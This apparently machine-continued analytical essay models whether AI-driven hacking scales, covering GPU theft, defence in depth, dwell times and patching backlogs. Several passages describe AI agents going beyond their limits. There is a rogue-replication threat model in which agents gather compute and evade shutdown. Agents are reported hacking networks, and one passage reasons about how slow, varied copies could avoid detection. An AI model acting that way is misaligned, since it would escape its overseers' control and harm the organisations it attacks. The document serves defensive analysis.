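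Disabling every GPU the worm can use would neutralise it, even if copies remained on cameras and printers, because those copies would have no model to generate their instructions. This contradicts the Toronto researchers' claim that disabling any subset of the captured machines would not neutralise the worm because the surviving copies would carry on. Defenders who can find the few machines running the model may not need to clean up all the others first.

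### A hundred stolen GPUs

Suppose an attacker has compromised 10,000 machines, and 1% of them have a GPU that can run a capable open-weight model. The attacker then has 100 usable GPUs. Renting them at $1 to $2 an hour each, the price Palisade gives for an A100, would cost $2,400 to $4,800 a day.

The 1% is an assumption, and the right figure depends on whose machines are hacked. It would be far too high for a botnet of home routers and too low for the servers of an AI company. An attacker who can rent GPUs saves money by stealing them but gains no new ability. Theft matters more to an attacker who can't pay, or who fears that a cloud company would notice how the GPUs were being used.

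A hundred hacked A100s could run 100 separate copies of Qwen3.6-27B. Their combined memory could hold four copies of a model the size of GPT-4, but running those copies would be impractical because the GPUs are scattered across the internet.

The stolen GPUs are also few compared with what AI companies use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts. (A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.) Even if all 100 stolen GPUs were H100s, OpenAI would have 17,000 times as much computing power. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to electricity, a single data centre drawing 100 megawatts would hold about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or 900 times what the attacker stole.

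### Where the GPUs are

The world has plenty of suitable GPUs. The Toronto researchers estimate that there are 15 to 20 million, based on Nvidia's data-centre revenue of about $472 billion over four years and reported prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million, so the estimate is rough. The researchers say most of these chips have at least 80 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which also counts chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, puts the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

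According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI separately estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents are in operation. If the five companies also own 71% of that, everyone else has about 4.6 million.

But a chip that Amazon owns may be easier to reach than Amazon's own systems, because cloud companies rent their GPUs to customers, some of whom choose weak passwords or leave software open to the internet. An intruder who gets in through one of these customers can use only the GPUs that the customer has rented or is allowed to rent, which may be just eight.

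Much less is known about how many of these machines an attacker could break into. Palisade says that only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, but doesn't give a number. An attacker could, however, target software that is common on machines with GPUs. Two of the five GPU machines in the Toronto network had flaws in notebook software, which data scientists use to write and run code and often install on computers with GPUs. Exploiting a flaw in such software would yield far more GPUs per captured machine than exploiting a flaw in a brand of camera.

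Hacked home computers could also run capable models if the models are small enough. In 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run open-weight models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

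Palisade concludes from the model's size that Qwen3.6-27B, the small model that copied itself in a third of attempts, already runs on consumer hardware. But its experiment used an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes would have to run a compressed version, with less room for the long records that a hacking agent builds up, and nobody has yet shown that this version hacks as well. Gaming computers are also off for much of the day, and their owners are likely to notice if a game runs badly.

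### What criminals do with stolen computers

Criminals already steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The Toronto researchers planted flaws in their network that two real mining campaigns, Kinsing and TeamTNT, had used to break into servers. Mining suits a botnet much better than running a large model does. Each machine can make its own guesses at a puzzle and send back a very short answer, so a thousand slow machines can do about a thousand times the work of one.

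An AI attacker could also use weak machines to make money, as miners do, and rent computing power with it, but old botnet prices suggest that this would not buy much. At the $100 to $180 per thousand machines that Herley cited, selling access to the other 9,900 machines in the example would bring in about $1,000 to $1,800, enough to rent 100 A100s for less than a day. The botnet that sent a third of the world's spam made $2.7 million, which could have paid for 150 to 300 A100s for a year. A ransom gang might make much more per machine, but its income would depend on the value of the victims, and most of the 10,000 machines would add nothing to it.

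A stolen cloud account is more useful than any of these machines, because the thief can start GPUs in a data centre and leave the bill to the account's owner. But cloud companies usually limit how many GPUs a customer can start, and the theft ends when somebody notices the bill and closes the account. A stolen account with an AI company lets the thief use a frontier model without any GPUs, though the company can cut the thief off.

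### Rogue replication

So far the attacker has been a person with a budget. METR's rogue replication threat model (2024) instead concerns AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown on their own. Such an agent could hack computers with GPUs, or get money, honestly or dishonestly, and rent them.

Palisade notes that a rogue frontier model faces extra barriers. It first has to copy out its own weights or somehow recreate itself, and then find hardware that can run it. It could instead install a smaller open-weight model, as Claude did with Qwen, but then a weaker model with a copy of the original's instructions would be spreading, rather than the original itself.

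The "Rogue Replication Timeline", a fictional forecast on the AI Alignment Forum, is a version of *AI 2027* in which developers release capable open-weight models in mid-2026. The number of rogue AI instances then reaches about 100,000 by November and about a million in early 2027. About 70% work to earn money, 20% engage in cyberwarfare, and the rest pursue other goals, some of them destructive.

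The forecast is a story and isn't evidence that this will happen, but its numbers are useful for comparing hacking with renting. If three instances can share an A100, as in the Toronto tests, 100,000 instances need about 33,000 A100s, a tiny part of the world's supply. At one GPU per 100 hacked machines, the instances would have to control 3.3 million machines at once, more than SRI International's estimate for the second version of Conficker. Renting the same GPUs would cost $800,000 to $1.6 million a day, or $8 to $16 per instance.

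An instance that could do even a little paid work might earn enough to rent the GPUs it runs on. Renting therefore looks like a more plausible way for a rogue population to grow than hacking random computers. Its growth would be limited by how much useful work (or fraud) the instances could find before they began competing with one another. Renting requires accounts, payments and sometimes proof of identity, all of which a cloud company can refuse. But a few rented GPUs look like any other customer's, and a human accomplice or a stolen identity may be enough to get past the checks. If hacking plays a large role, it may be as a way to steal the money to rent GPUs.

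Anthropic and OpenAI have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules since METR described the threat. According to Palisade, Anthropic originally treated it as a reason to apply stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from its list of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases. These changes show the companies' priorities but don't measure how much computing power a rogue model could get. Both companies made them before Palisade published its results.

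### One big break-in

A good objection to focusing on botnets is that an attacker who wants computing power should target a data centre instead of ordinary machines. At the 1% rate, one cluster of 10,000 GPUs supplies as much computing power as a million hacked machines. The cluster is more useful in practice because its GPUs have the fast links needed to run the largest models.

Such a cluster is also much harder to capture and keep. If an attempt on it has a 1% chance of success, the average yield is 100 GPUs, the same as from the 10,000 hacked machines, but 99 times out of 100 the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker tries 20 such clusters and the attempts are independent, the chance of capturing at least one is 18%. Growth would then depend on a few hard break-ins, with long periods of no progress and perhaps one large jump. A steady growth rate measured on small machines would be almost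 no help in predicting when the jump might come.

How long the attacker keeps the GPUs matters as much as how many there are. Taking over all 10,000 for two hours supplies 833 GPU-days, while using a hundred GPUs unnoticed for ten days supplies 1,000 GPU-days. Palisade cites ten days as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. Data-centre GPUs are expensive and their owners try to keep them busy, so taking over the whole cluster would interrupt somebody's work almost at once. Quietly using 1% of the cluster would be safer, but the attacker would then have only 100 GPUs, though with better connections between them.

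An AI system that its developer runs in such a data centre already has its weights on hardware that can run them. To gain more computing power, it needs access to more of the developer's machines, not a way in from the internet. The OpenAI agents that probed the company's research network in June were in this position. For such a system, security between parts of the data centre matters more than the number of vulnerable computers elsewhere.

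## Does a larger attack get detected sooner?

Every attempt to break in gives defenders a chance to notice the attacker. If each attempt independently escapes notice with probability u, the chance that k attempts all escape is

u^k

If each attempt independently has a 95% chance of escaping notice, the chance that all of them do is 60% for ten attempts, 8% for 50, and 0.6% for 100.

Detection reduces the value of repeated attempts. In the earlier example, 100 tries with a 1% chance each gave a 63% chance of success. Suppose each try also has a 5% chance of alerting the target's owner, who then shuts the attacker out. The chance of getting in falls to about 16%, even with unlimited tries, because each try is five times as likely to raise an alarm as to succeed.

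This limit applies only to tries made one after another. An attacker with 100 instances can make 100 tries at once, before anybody reacts to an alarm, which brings the chance of success back to 63%. The owner will almost certainly notice, but perhaps too late. A larger attack can therefore be detected sooner and still do better than a small one.

### What one captured copy gives away

Machines that the attacker already controls can also expose it. If each machine has a 0.1% chance of being discovered each day, an attacker with one machine keeps it for nearly three years on average. An attacker with 1,000 machines has a 63% chance of losing at least one on the first day. Losing one matters little if the discovery doesn't help defenders find the other 999.

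A larger attack usually reveals clues that can help defenders detect it. Copies of an AI attacker may use the same tools, contact the same server or download the same enormous file of weights. A defender who finds one copy can tell others what to look for. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that an email or security company can use what it learns from one customer to protect all the others.

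The next table uses the same 0.1% chance of discovery. It assumes that after any discovery, half of the other copies have a trait that lets their owners find and remove them the same day.

| Machines held | Chance that somebody finds at least one that day | Average share lost that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 32% |

A worm that infects 10% more machines each day would grow at 100 machines, but at 1,000 it would lose machines faster than it added them. Real defenders rarely act within a day, but even if they took a week, the losses would still rise with size.

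The attacker can try to make the copies less alike, for example by having each one write its own tools. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that human intruders already change their servers and software so quickly that lists of known warning signs are no longer enough, and advises defenders to look for unusual behaviour instead. Copies of one model may keep the same habits even when their code differs, but it's unclear how easily defenders could recognise those habits.

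### How many defences are enough?

Most organisations have more than one defence. Security specialists call it "defence in depth" when an attacker must get past several separate defences. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025, revised May 2026), Lohn asks how many defences are needed if AI lets attackers make huge numbers of genuinely different attempts.

Suppose there are n independent defences, and each fails with probability p. An attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach in N attempts is

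L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

This is the repeated-attempts formula with pⁿ as the chance per try. In one of Lohn's examples, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach in five attempts to about 0.1%. Each added defence stops 57% of the attempts that would otherwise have got through. About 17 more defences would therefore offset a millionfold rise in attempts.

The table shows how many defences keep the risk no higher than in that example.

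| Attempts | Defences that each fail 43% of the time | Defences that each fail 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 19 | 7 |
| 5 million | 27 | 10 |
| 5 billion | 35 | 13 |

An organisation that stays at ten weak defences does badly. About 3,200 attempts give the attackers an even chance of a breach.

Defences can also work by slowing an intruder until somebody notices. Let τ be the time it takes to break one defence and λ the rate at which defenders discover intruders. The chance of getting past all n defences unnoticed is e^(−λτn). If discovery takes as long on average as breaking one defence, λτ is 1, and an intruder gets past ten defences about once in 22,000 attempts. An intruder who works twice as fast succeeds about once in 150. Doubling either the number of defences or the rate of discovery restores the original odds, but a faster attacker also has time for more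 attempts.

### Attackers that learn

In those formulas, every attempt starts from scratch. Lohn also considers attackers that learn, so that once an attacker has broken a defence, it stays broken for that attacker. If each attempt has a chance p of breaking the next defence, the attacker fails n(1 − p)/p times on average before breaking all n. With A separate attackers, each of whose attempts escapes notice with probability u, Lohn's formula is

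L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1−p)/p))^A

Lohn considers 100,000 attackers against 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and defenders detect 5% of attempts. The average attacker fails 285 times before breaking all 15, and the chance that all 285 failures go unnoticed is about one in 2.2 million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers gets through undetected is therefore about 4.4%, in line with Lohn's "less than 5%". By his calculation, doubling the number of defences, the attempts needed per defence or the detection rate would cut that risk to about one in 100 million.

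The formula badly underestimates the risk because it uses the average number of failures for every attacker, and some attackers are lucky and fail less often. In this example, each attempt is as likely to break the defence as to be noticed, so an attacker has roughly an even chance of getting past each defence unnoticed. The chance of getting past all 15 is about 1 in 32,768, the same as tossing 15 heads in a row, so about three of the 100,000 attackers should manage it.

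Allowing for luck raises the breach risk to 87% if defenders can also detect successful attempts, and to 99% if they can detect only failures. Keeping the risk below 5% requires 21 or 22 defences instead of 15. Doubling the detection rate with 15 defences cuts the risk to between 0.2% and 1.2%, which is far above one in 100 million. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, because each extra defence roughly halves the risk and so offsets a doubling of the attackers.

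This result might not hold if the attackers cooperate. Lohn assumes that they don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a great deal. If 100,000 attackers each made one attempt and shared the results, at least one would almost certainly break the first defence, and they could all move on to the second. They would need only 15 rounds, but they would set off about 5,000 alarms in the first, so they couldn't stay hidden. The outcome would depend on whether defenders could repair or disconnect their systems before the fifteenth round.

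Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, gives a formula for a similar race, in which attackers keep breaking defences and defenders keep repairing them. The defenders need

n > number of attackers × time to find and repair a broken defence / time to break one

If breaking a defence takes one attacker a day and repairing it takes five days, defenders need more than five defences against one attacker and more than 500 against a hundred. The number of defences needed grows in proportion to the number of attackers. Lohn calls repairing defences as they are broken "whack-a-mole" and considers it untenable for organisations that face many attackers.

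Lohn's later model also leaves out how catching one attacker can help defenders stop others. After catching one, defenders may change a stolen password or patch a flaw that many other attackers were using. Each fix stops more attackers when more of them rely on the same weaknesses.

### Defences that fail together, or don't exist

The number of defences needed depends heavily on whether they fail independently. In his 2019 paper, Lohn allows for shared weaknesses by multiplying pⁿ by f^(n−1), where f is greater than 1 if defences tend to fail together. If f is 1.5 and p is 43%, each defence after the first fails about 65% of the time against an attempt that has beaten the earlier ones. Offsetting a millionfold rise in attempts then takes 32 more defences, compared with 17 if they fail independently.

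A flaw that lets an attacker past every defence at once is worse, because adding layers doesn't help. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker has found such a flaw, the risk of a breach is at least 1%. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intruders who attack the system that runs a company's virtual machines. These intruders can copy data from the machines without touching the security software inside them.

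Similarity among attackers helps defenders, since a thousand identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Lohn's 2019 paper concludes that this helps defenders more than similarity among defences hurts them. But its formula for similar attackers can give a negative probability of a breach when there are many attackers, so it only weakly supports that conclusion at large scale.

Extra defences also cost money and inconvenience staff. Lohn suggests a pricing rule under which, in its simplest form, one defence that fails 10% of the time costs as much as four that each fail 40% of the time. The four together are the better purchase because they let through only 2.6% of attempts if their failures are independent. But staff would have to put up with four sets of restrictions and false alarms. The Golden Gate Institute warns that a malfunctioning detection tool can send a security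 team so many alerts that it ignores real ones.

Many organisations have far fewer defences than Lohn's examples assume. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) examines 661 cases handled by the security company's response teams, 84% of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Investigators found that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, was missing in 59% of cases, and they found unprotected systems in 29%. Some firewalls kept records for only 24 hours. These organisations needed help with an attack, so their defences were probably worse than average. With three defences that each fail 43% of the time, an organisation has a 56% chance of a breach after ten attempts.

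### Attackers who will accept any target

Lohn's formula gives the risk to one organisation, but many attackers don't care which organisation they break into. Suppose a million organisations each have the ten defences from his example, and attackers make five attempts on each. Each organisation has about a 0.1% risk of being breached, so the attackers can expect about 1,080 breaches. To reduce that to one, each of the million organisations would have to add nine defences.

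Spreading the attempts out also makes the attack harder to detect. If defenders notice 5% of attempts, about 226,000 of the million organisations notice at least one. If those organisations shared what they saw, they would recognise the campaign almost immediately. If each one treats its alarm as a minor local problem, nobody may realise how large the attack is. A larger attack on one organisation is noticed sooner, but an attack that grows by adding organisations may not be, unless those organisations share information.

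### How long intruders stay hidden

The best-known figures on dwell time come from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Sophos's cases run from November 2024 to October 2025.

| Cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| Mandiant, all cases | 14 days |
| Victim discovered the intruder (52% of cases) | 9 days |
| Outside organisation told the victim (34%) | 25 days |
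| Attacker told the victim, usually in a ransom note (14%) | 7 days |
| Espionage | 122 days |
| Sophos, all cases | 3 days |
| Customers who called in investigators | 5 days |
| Customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring | 2 days |

Mandiant's overall median time to detection was 416 days in 2011. It fell to 10 days in 2023, which matches the figure Palisade cites, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who got IT jobs under false identities.

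Changes in the mix of cases can move these medians even if defenders get no better or worse. SecurityBrief UK reports that an earlier fall in Sophos's figure, from four days to two, came from adding monitored customers to the data. The figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions. Neither company breaks down dwell time by attack size, so the data can't directly show whether larger attacks get caught sooner.

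For a spreading attack, the average length of an intrusion matters more than the median, because the reproduction number depends on the average. In 2025, nearly 12% of Mandiant's cases had lasted more than six months. Mandiant reports these lengths in ranges, and even if every case were at the bottom of its range, the average would be about 45 days, three times the median. However, 45 days is probably too long to assume for a worm, because the longest intrusions involved people who took great care to stay hidden. For example, intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program for keeping secret access to a network, lasted 393 days on average.

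Nearly all this evidence concerns human attackers. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, and Sophos's responders verified only one case of an attacker using generative AI, which involved a fake video. In the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents about two days after they first read its files, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

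### Speed or concealment

Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another stealing data or demanding a ransom. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and the handover to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. Spies have instead become slower, spending months on parts of a network that nobody monitors closely.

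Either approach can make sense. In the invented example below, an intruder has a 1% chance per day of being discovered even when it does almost nothing. Faster activity looks more suspicious, so the chance that defenders notice each action rises in proportion to the number of actions per day. The last two columns show how much the intruder gets done before defenders shut it out, depending on how long they take to respond after noticing.

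| Actions per day | Chance of noticing each action | Average time unnoticed | Total actions if response takes an hour | Total actions if response takes two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99 days | 99 | 101 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50 days | 500 | 520 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 day | 103 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 14 minutes | 52 | 2,010 |

If defenders respond within an hour, the intruder does best at ten actions a day. If they take two days, the fastest intruder gets the most done, despite being noticed within minutes. Better alarms help little against a fast intruder unless somebody acts on them quickly. Acting quickly is difficult outside working hours, when criminals launched 88% of the ransomware in Sophos's cases.

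AI could make attackers faster, but Lohn notes that many of their tasks can't be sped up much. Network scans are already automated, phishers have to wait for a person to respond, and network speed limits how fast attackers can copy files. Defenders can also slow attackers down by requiring human approval for risky actions or limiting how fast anyone can transfer data. Sophos expects AI to increase the speed and volume of attacks in the short term, and thinks the resulting noise may help defenders, especially against unskilled attackers.

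Patience may be a greater advantage for AI attackers than speed. A human intruder who works slowly at one company gives up the chance to work elsewhere, whereas keeping extra copies of a model waiting costs little. A thousand copies, each taking ten actions a day at a different company, take 10,000 actions a day in total, and every company sees only one slow intruder. The copies must have little in common, or one discovery could expose hundreds of them. They must also be skilled enough to avoid notice. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* suggests that an AI system less expert than a human hacker might exchange more data with its controller and give itself away.

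A worm that spreads this way also grows more slowly. If capturing a machine takes 300 actions, a copy limited to ten actions a day takes a month to produce another copy.

### When attacks provoke a response

Even an attacker that no single victim can stop may do enough damage to provoke a wider response. The Golden Gate Institute calls such responses "thermostatic effects". As attacks increase, companies spend more on security, software makers give it higher priority, and police and governments go after the attackers. The institute mentions a ransomware gang that apologised after one of its partners attacked a children's hospital.

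This implies that a large increase in attempts may produce a proportionally smaller increase in successful attacks. Suppose defenders react to every 1% rise in successful attacks by cutting the success rate per attempt by 1%. Doubling the number of attempts then raises the number of successful attacks by 41%. The 1% figure is only an assumption. The Golden Gate Institute describes the mechanism but doesn't measure its strength.

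Some responses begin only after serious harm. In *Attack Chain Analyses*, the institute expects the threat of prosecution to limit phishing and attacks that flood websites with traffic "only if things get much worse". A spy who steals secrets unnoticed may provoke no response. Some attackers, such as a state already at war or, presumably, an AI system acting on its own, have little to fear from retaliation.

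Society also reacts much more slowly than some attacks spread. Slammer infected most of its targets within minutes, so new laws or larger security budgets could only have helped against later worms. The slow adaptive worm in the earlier example would give governments and companies weeks to respond, but only if someone noticed it while it was still small.

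## Do patches use up exploits faster than AI finds them?

Defenders have economies of scale too, because a patch is as easy to copy as an exploit. A software maker writes it once and can send it to a million customers for almost nothing. The attacker's cost formula, F/N + c, also works for defenders if F is the cost of writing the patch and c is the cost of installing it on one machine. If F is $20,000 and c is $5, protecting a million machines costs $5.02 each.

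Installation also causes much of the delay. An organisation may have to check that the patch doesn't break its own software, then wait for a night when it can restart the machine. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing program Samba, mentions colleagues whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades to their cloud software. By contrast, small programs on those colleagues' workstations update automatically.

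### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They describe a conflict with a "contest success function", which gives the attacker's expected success for each pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S measures success. They increase A and D in a fixed ratio to see how the balance changes with size. They also calculate the least an attacker must invest to reach a chosen level of success against a given defender.

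For zero-days, S is the number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender doesn't. If the software has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, then

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The second is the fraction of flaws the defender has missed.

Suppose there are ten flaws. If the attacker and defender each invest 1 unit, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days. That number rises to 2.5 if each invests 5 units, then falls to 0.9 at 9 units and zero at 10. To expect one zero-day, an attacker must invest 1.1 units against a defender who invests 1, only 2 units against a defender who invests 5, and 10 units against a defender who invests 9.

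Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "OD-scaling", short for offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps along its border that a larger one can fill.

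Scale doesn't help the defender in every conflict. When a warship is attacked with missiles, Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis suggests that the attacker probably keeps gaining as both sides fire more, because too many defensive missiles would interfere with one another. Software defenders benefit from scale only if they can find and fix nearly every flaw.

### A hundred flaws

The next example is a simplified version of their model, changed so that each side can waste effort finding the same flaw twice. A program has 100 flaws. Both sides put in effort x, and each side finds any given flaw with probability 1 − e^−x. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker finds is

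100(1 − e^−x)e^−x

| Effort on each side (x) | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws only the attacker finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | over 99% |
| 0.69 | 50 | 25 | over 99% |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 99% |
| 9.2 | 100 | 0.01 | 1% |

The attacker has the most zero-days when each side has found half the flaws. More searching after that reduces the number, but at first it barely hinders an attacker who needs only one. Raising the effort from 0.69 to 3 removes four fifths of the attacker's zero-days but still leaves a 99% chance of having at least one. To be safe, the defender needs either a far more thorough search or other defences behind the flawed program.

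The example assumes that the stock of flaws is fixed, that the two sides search independently and that defenders repair everything they find immediately. Assuming independence probably overstates the attacker's advantage. If each side finds 50 flaws independently, the defender misses 25 of the attacker's. If they use similar tools and the defender finds 80% of the attacker's flaws, it misses only 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe also conclude that overlap favours defenders, and they suggest that highly optimised tools may overlap more than human searchers do. For this reason, they consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but in the long term they expect it to favour defence if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

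### New code and slow repairs

Programmers do keep adding flaws. Suppose they add ten a month, and each side takes ten months on average to find any given flaw. The attacker finds half of them first and then has an average of ten months before the defender catches up. In the long run the attacker therefore holds

10 × ½ × 10 = 50 zero-days

If both sides become ten times faster, the number falls to five. The attackers' early advantage is gone because this calculation assumes both sides have already had years to work through the old code.

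Slow repairs change the result much more. The next table adds a six-week delay between when the defender finds a flaw and when it's removed from the machines.

| Average time each side takes to find a flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, with instant repair | Flaws the attacker can use, with a six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 50 | 58 |
| 1 month | 5 | 16 |
| 3 days | 0.5 | 15 |

With instant repair, searching a hundred times faster removes 99% of the attacker's usable flaws. With the repair delay, it removes about three quarters, and searching even faster would remove almost no more. The attacker finds each new flaw within days and can use it until the patch is in place, so the number of usable flaws is roughly the number added per month multiplied by the months needed to repair them. Only writing safer code or repairing faster can bring the number of usable flaws below 15.

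### Are flaws few or plentiful?

In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found the same one. If he was right, fixing the flaw takes little away from attackers, and defenders' situation is close to the top rows of these tables. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart for the research organisation RAND, supports Rescorla's argument. They call it the most sophisticated analysis of rediscovery at the time, but not conclusive.

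AI tools seem to have made rediscovery common. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported in April 2026 that independent groups using language models were submitting the same flaws during the embargo, when a project keeps a flaw secret while it prepares a fix. Bagnall says that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba are now reported more than once.

That fraction allows a rough guess at how many flaws remain. If every flaw is equally easy to find and receives an average of λ reports, the share of discovered flaws with two or more reports is

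1 − λe^−λ/(1 − e^−λ)

This equals a third when λ is about 0.76, which means searchers have found 53% of the flaws. The true share is probably lower, because the easy flaws get most of the duplicate reports while harder ones get none. Bagnall's figure is also one developer's impression of one project.

Frequent rediscovery makes each patch more valuable, since the patch is more likely to fix a flaw that an attacker has already found. It also makes leaving a known flaw unpatched riskier. Some people on the mailing list where Lang and Bagnall were writing concluded that projects should treat any flaw found by a language model as public knowledge and stop keeping such flaws secret. Bagnall replied that language models also make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more that everybody gets the patch at the same time. The Toronto worm supports his concern,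 since it often succeeded against flaws that had become public only weeks earlier.

The web browser Firefox offers different evidence about the stock of vulnerabilities. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed another 271 vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

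The first search found only about 7.5% of the two searches' combined total, so it had not come close to exhausting the flaws. As with fuzzing, a better tool brought a new set of flaws within reach, though some of the difference could also come from a longer search. The number of flaws the next model finds in the same code would be more informative, because a steep fall would suggest that Mozilla is running out of flaws to fix.

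### Finding outpaces fixing

Project Glasswing is the largest of these defensive searches for which detailed figures are public. Anthropic started it in April 2026, giving about 50 partners, including makers of widely used software, access to Mythos Preview before attackers could get a similar model. Anthropic said that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

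Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and which often depend on volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and as serious as the model estimated.

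Repairs were much slower. Of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to the projects, 75 had patches. Some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly. Anthropic says a patch took two weeks on average, but this early average is probably too low because it can include only flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

Anthropic publishes running totals for flaws of every severity. The May figures below are from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* by Coopersmith (2026), who copied them the day after the announcement. The November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

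| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over this period, and projects patched about three. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years even if nobody reported another flaw.

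The backlog isn't a count of exploits that attackers hold. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and maintainers sometimes issue a patch without announcing it. Most of the model's output hasn't reached maintainers at all. November's total of 37,966 "candidates" includes every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). But the backlog leaves out a vulnerability as soon as the project releases a patch, even if few users have installed it.

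Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, disputes some of these figures. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. He found that Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that way. He also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, which fits the other evidence of rediscovery.

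In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier writes that something about the data seems "fishy" and complains that Anthropic is asking people to trust results it won't release. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. These objections cast doubt on the exact counts and on how dangerous the flaws are, but not on the claim that finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Garrity makes the same point, and Schneier notes that almost none of the flaws had patches.

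Companies can patch flaws quickly when they control the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for finding and repairing flaws, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100, or about 100 a day. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because these customers were repairing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process. Using more AI to find flaws won't speed up open-source fixes much.

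So far AI-discovered flaws have not led to an unusual number of known attacks. CyberScoop (2026) reports that VulnCheck identified 1,061 published vulnerabilities found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities published in that period. But attackers don't publish the flaws they find, so this sample consists mostly of flaws that somebody wanted repaired. It is little evidence of how many flaws attackers have found with AI and kept for themselves.

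### Attacks before the patch and after it

Mandiant estimates that the mean "time to exploit" fell to −7 days in 2025, so attackers began using a flaw, on average, a week before its patch came out. The figure was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The average can be negative even if most exploitation starts after the patch. If attackers used four flaws 30 days early and six flaws 8 days late, the average would be −7.2 days. The estimate also covers only flaws that attackers used, and attackers never use most flaws.

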